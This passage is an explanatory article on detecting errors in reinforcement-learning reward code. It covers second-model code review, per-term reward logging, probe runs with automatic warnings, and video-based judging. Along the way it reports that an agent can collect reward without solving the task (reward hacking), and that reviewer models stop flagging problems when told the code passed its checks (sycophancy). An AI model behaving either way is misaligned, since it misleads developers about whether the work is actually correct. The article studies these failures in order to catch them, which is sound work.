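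A reviewer can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason. When the models correctly rejected a solution, their explanations described the symptom, such as a wrong output, in at least 91% of cases, but identified the kind of mistake in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the tasks. They identified wrong operators, the category closest to a reversed sign, slightly less than half the time. GPT-4o graded the explanations, so these figures depend partly on its judgement.

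Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running the reviewer's corrected version alongside the original. The system overruled the reviewer's complaint if both versions passed the tests and behaved the same, or if the original passed and the correction failed. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 55% to 16% on one set of tasks and from 69% to 29% on another, while acceptance of faulty code rose slightly in most cases.

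A developer can likewise test a critic's complaint about reward code with the executable checks described earlier. Suppose the critic rewrites the line that refers to the wrong entity. On a step where only the boss loses 20 health, the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 0.05, and the designer's formula shows which is correct. If both versions return the same value for every generated state, the developer can probably ignore the complaint.

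### Does a second model help?

The case for a second model is that it costs little and reads every line each time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review with seven recent coding models in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. A cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed each finished task in a new conversation and returned its findings for repair. Depending on the instructions, this raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on command-line tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on bugs from real software projects. The total cost rose by 13% to 25% on the command-line tasks and by at most 4% on the bugs. Using four reviewers that worked independently raised success on the command-line tasks by about another three points.

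In one of these tasks, a model translated a COBOL program to Python, and the translation passed the model's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original format had none. The critic could run code, however, so the gains don't show what it would have found by reading alone.

The main objection to using another model as the reviewer is that models make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself, and that two models from the same family are likely to miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of errors will both miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models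 share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much the errors missed by two reviews overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), with five planted errors in each. One review by the same model in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by that model found only 8 more, whereas a review by GPT-5.4 instead found 29 more, for a total of 85, or 57%. If the two models had missed errors independently, their combined reviews would have found about 64%, so even models from different developers seem to miss the same errors more often than chance would predict.

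GPT-5.4 may have found the extra errors because it is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Claude reviews also varied widely between runs, and Song couldn't check their records against the model's original output. On the code modules, Claude's F1 score was 41% and GPT-5.4's was 37%.

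*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of reviewer had a large effect in an experiment on 116 competitive programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, and had to return a final program without running the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
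| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 repaired many of its own drafts, so a model's review of its own code can be useful. But it broke more of Claude's drafts than it repaired. The model that wrote better programs was also the better reviewer, which fits Song's result on code. A critic's skill therefore matters more than whether it comes from another company. The broken drafts are also a reason to have the critic report problems instead of editing the file, since a wrong edit can add a silent error to correct code, while a wrong report only wastes a few minutes.

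### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer needs the designer's formula. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's overall score, but its F1 score on code fell from 37% to 30%. Song didn't test whether chance could explain that drop. For reward code, a stronger reason to provide the formula is that no reader can tell from the boss-fight code alone whether the designer wanted to reward the boss's lost health or the player's.

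Telling a model that code is correct can make it miss problems. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) studied "code smells", signs of poor design such as overlong functions. When the prompt said that the code had passed an automated analysis, two models almost stopped reporting problems. In one case, Llama 3.1 went from finding half of the overlong functions to finding almost none. The result may not apply to newer models or to calculation errors, but a developer loses nothing by leaving a sentence such as "all tests pass" out of the prompt.

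The evidence is less clear on whether to hide the writer's explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared critics that worked from the task alone with critics that also considered the writer's assumptions and claims. Working from the task alone gave gains 1.0 to 1.5 points larger in three comparisons and 2.2 points smaller in the fourth. An explanation can also help a reviewer, as the comment above the faulty health test in the cow function does. A reasonable compromise is to have the critic compare the code with the formula before reading the explanation.

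The second model can also write the reward term itself, from the formula and the variable definitions, without seeing the first version. The developer can then compare the two versions on the same states. Both models could still make the same mistake, but using a different form for the second version may reduce that risk. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications and looked at pairs in which both were wrong. On one set of tasks, the two specifications had the same wrong meaning in 10.1% of pairs written in a single formal language and 5.7% of pairs written in two different ones. On another set, the figures were 25.2% and 21.9%. For the boss fight, the second model could write each term as a spreadsheet formula instead of Python.

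## What can be detected once training has begun?

If tests and reviewers miss an error, training gives the developer another chance to find it, because the agent gets into thousands of situations that nobody thought to test. But an agent with a faulty reward and an agent that needs more practice can both go a long time without winning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models by reinforcement learning, warns that developers can't distinguish the two from the loss curve, which plots the training algorithm's own error.

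### Logging each term

Suppose two agents are learning the boss fight, one with the correct code and one with the wrong-entity code. Neither has won yet, and both average a return of 1.5. The table shows the average total of each reward term per episode (both runs are invented).

| Term | Correct code, still learning | Wrong-entity code |
|---|---|---|
| Boss health lost | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Player health lost | −0.3 | −0.5 |
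| New furthest distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half-health bonus | 0.2 | 0 |
| Win | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The returns match, but the terms in the last column can't all be right. A boss term of 1.0 means the boss lost all its health, so the agent should also have received the half-health bonus and the reward for winning. The two health terms also reveal the error, because under the faulty code the boss term is −2 times the player term in every episode, whereas in a real fight the two characters' losses vary separately.

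Verma recommends recording, for each episode, everything the agent did, the value of each reward term and the version of the reward code. The version matters when a coding agent keeps rewriting the function, because a jump in the reward curve may come from an edit rather than from learning. In one of Verma's projects, a language model learned to answer questions by searching, with extra reward for backing up its answers, keeping costs down and avoiding repeated searches. Those extra terms improved while the share of correct answers fell, and the total reward looked fine throughout. The terms were calculated correctly but combined badly, and a total that looks fine can hide a miscalculated term in the same way.

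Verma also advises checking each term's actual contribution along with its weight. With a wrong denominator, the boss term still has a weight of 1 but contributes 4 to a win. The earlier check on running totals also works during training. The training program can record each term's lowest and highest episode totals and compare them with the formula's limits, which are 0 and 1 for the boss and distance terms and −0.5 and 0 for the player term.

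### Counting wins and watching episodes

The success metric should come from a source that the reward code doesn't use, such as the game's victory screen. It shows whether the agent is learning the task but, if the agent isn't, it doesn't show why. A return above 2.2 without a win proves that something is wrong, because an agent could earn at most 2.2 for covering the level and nearly killing the boss.

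The developer can also watch the episodes with the highest returns. One large term can determine that ranking, so it is useful to then watch the episodes with the highest total for each term. With the wrong-entity code, the episodes with the highest boss term show the player dying next to an unhurt boss.

The next table lists what each signal would probably show for the seven errors. It assumes that the boss never heals.

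| Error | Log of the affected term | Episode total within limits? | Win rate | Episodes with the highest total for that term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | always −2 × the player term | yes | probably stays near 0 | player dies |
| Level in place of a change | grows with episode length | no | probably stays near 0 | long stalls with a healthy boss |
| Reversed subtraction | never above 0 | no | probably stays near 0 | boss unhurt |
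| Wrong denominator | up to 4 | no, once the boss loses over 100 health | can rise normally | real wins |
| Integer division | 0 even when the boss loses health | yes | may rise slowly | all tied |
| Inverted comparison | bonus on the first step | yes | can rise normally | all tied, even with the boss unhurt |
| Value carried across a reset | often negative on the first step | sometimes not | can rise normally | mostly good fights |

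The log can reveal all seven errors, but correct code can produce some of the same patterns. A boss term of 0 could result from integer division or from an agent that hasn't hit the boss yet. Comparing the log with a video or a separate count of hits shows which is the cause.

Some tools look for faults in training automatically. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Rajendran and Khomh, 2024) describes one that monitors a training run and applies rules about how learning normally behaves. In an evaluation with 15 developers, RLExplorer identified 3.6 times more defects than manual debugging. But rules that apply to every game can't check whose health a variable holds, so they are more likely to detect the effects of a wrong variable than the cause.

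### Probe runs with automatic warnings

Wang and colleagues built a system that tests a reward function in a short probe run and has the model revise it. For the grid puzzles, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a reward function, and the system checks that the code runs.
2. The system trains an agent on the function for 500 episodes.
3. It measures the success rate and the mean reward per episode. If the success rate is at least 95%, no revision is needed.
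4. If the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the system warns that the agent is collecting reward without solving the task. If the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping is too weak.
5. The model receives its previous code, the measurements, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a new version.
6. After at most three revisions, the system trains a new agent from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

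A third warning, for a success rate that has stopped improving, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it can't occur in a 500-episode probe.

In the researchers' example from DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door puzzle, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key, and its probe run had a success rate of 29%. The model removed that bonus in its first revision, and the next two probes reached 67% and 78%. None of the warnings applies at those success rates, so the model presumably relied on the measurements and the list of common faults to improve the function.

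The warnings also don't identify misread interfaces, the fault closest to a silent calculation error. In a separate exercise, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 revised functions. The main fault was a misread interface in 17 of them and repeated small rewards in 23. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same functions and identified all 17 misread interfaces, with one false positive. Only the fixed list addressed misread interfaces, with a reminder that MiniGrid's action numbers are not directions.

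Whether 0.5 is a suitable threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. In the boss fight, an agent that has learned to walk the level but not to fight earns 1.0 under the correct code, which would trigger the first warning. A threshold of 2.2 would avoid this false alarm, but it would miss the wrong-entity code, because an agent that loses the fight under that code can't earn more than 1.7.

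### How much did the revisions help?

The full procedure raised the average success rate from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues also ran several comparisons to find out why. Each figure comes from about ten training runs.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
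| Revision with measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with measurements and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with measurements, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Longer training explains none of the gain on DoorKey but perhaps some of it on KeyCorridor. The fixed list explains much of the rest. Adding the warnings raised success by another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both differences could be due to chance. Almost all of the DoorKey difference comes from one run, which succeeded 1% of the time without the warnings and 100% with them, adding 9.9 points to the average over ten runs.

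Another test removed one warning at a time, with only three runs per condition. Without the warning about collecting reward, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and the researchers suggest that the warning had been raising false alarms. But success fell from 71% to 18% without the warning about stalled progress, which could never have been triggered. Since success can fall by 53 points after a change that has no effect, the 29-point rise is weak evidence that removing the reward warning helped.

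The smaller experiment with the full interface description allowed a stricter test, in which the researchers compared each first version with its own revision using the same random seeds.

| Model | Puzzle | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
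| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't show that revision is useless, because many first versions left little room for improvement. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four changed runs, the lowest p-value the test can give is 0.125, so the result couldn't have been significant even without the correction.

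A simple search did about as well as revision with warnings. Haiku wrote two functions, the system kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice using only the measurements. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, the search reached success rates of 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings, but neither difference was significant. A developer with a small budget could therefore put the list of known faults in the first prompt and use probe runs to choose between several functions. A higher success rate still doesn't show that the chosen function is free of calculation errors.

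### A misread variable in the warning system

The false alarms on the simulated running and hopping robots happened because the auditing code misread a variable. The `is_success` field held a valid value, but "false" meant that success was undefined, and the first warning's rule treated it as failure. The running robot's mean reward was about 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5, so any reward function that worked at all triggered the warning. The effect on the final returns is less clear. The running robot's average return was 2,040 with the revised functions and 2,190 with the unrevised ones, while the hopping robot's was 525 with the revised functions and 485 with the unrevised ones. Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

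The replacement rule compares the two halves of the probe run. It warns if the average return in the second half is less than 90% of that in the first, or if the two averages are within 5% of each other. But it can't detect an agent that is getting better at earning the wrong reward, such as the wrong-entity agent that learns to die at the end of the level.

Developers can guard against this kind of misreading by storing `None` when success is undefined, because Python stops with an error if the code tries to average it. They can also replay a known success before training and check that the field becomes true.

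### Judging behaviour from video

A success metric can also miss bad behaviour, such as a robot throwing a package that it should push. *RDA*, the system by Lee and colleagues, first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. A model then compares video frames from an episode of the trained agent with the value of each reward term at each step. It describes what the agent did in each subtask and gives the subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system uses these reports to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

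According to the model's output in one round, the robot was leaning its upper body against the package, and the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at one step and 0.25 at another. The revised code multiplied the pushing reward by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the robot had to use both hands to earn it.

Lee and colleagues compared *RDA* with *Eureka*, using GPT-5 and the same training budget for both. They measured alignment (how well the behaviour followed the instruction) by having GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each trained policy.

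| Tasks | Measure | *RDA* | *Eureka* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On the humanoid tasks, *RDA* followed the instructions better but succeeded less often. Much of the improvement in behaviour seems to come from video. In a test on one task of each type, adding video analysis to a version of *Eureka* that reused earlier training raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Since a language model also judged alignment, some of the gain could reflect preferences shared by the two models.

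The same method could expose a wrong-entity error, for example if the video shows the boss's health bar falling while the boss term stays at 0. Lee and colleagues didn't test the method on planted calculation errors. Their prompt also tells the model to use the reward values when deciding whether a subtask succeeded, so a faulty log could mislead the model. An incorrect boss term of 1.0, for instance, would look like evidence that the agent had beaten the boss. It would be safer to have the model estimate the boss's lost health from the video before it sees the log. Small losses might still be hard to see, since a blow that takes 20 of 400 health shortens the bar by only 5%.

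### A planned benchmark for explanation methods

Many other methods try to explain what an agent has learned. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether these explanations help someone repair a faulty agent. It presents a design and hypotheses for the benchmark, EvalXRL, but no results yet.

The researchers plan to add known faults to training code or environments and have a coding agent fix them. Each attempt receives the score

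score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each word stands for that agent's performance, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent scores 20 points in a game, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair score is 0.75.

The coding agent will use one explanation method at a time. One candidate breaks the agent's reward into its separate terms, and another selects short clips of important moments. For comparison, the coding agent will have no explanation method in some attempts and a plain description of the fault in others. The researchers plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method.

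An earlier study that Rachum and colleagues review gives some reason for optimism. The researchers hid the ship's position from an agent playing Space Invaders. Non-experts identified this flaw 57% of the time, but 90% of the time when they were shown how changes to the screen would alter the agent's actions.

Rachum and colleagues also predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. In the boss fight, an accurate report that the agent avoids the boss could lead a coding agent to increase the weight of the boss term. If the subtraction in that term is reversed, the larger weight would strengthen the avoidance.

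The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a limit on rewards that makes large and small treasures look equally valuable. None makes the reward code read the wrong variable, but each fault is a patch to the code, so one that swaps two health variables would be easy to add.
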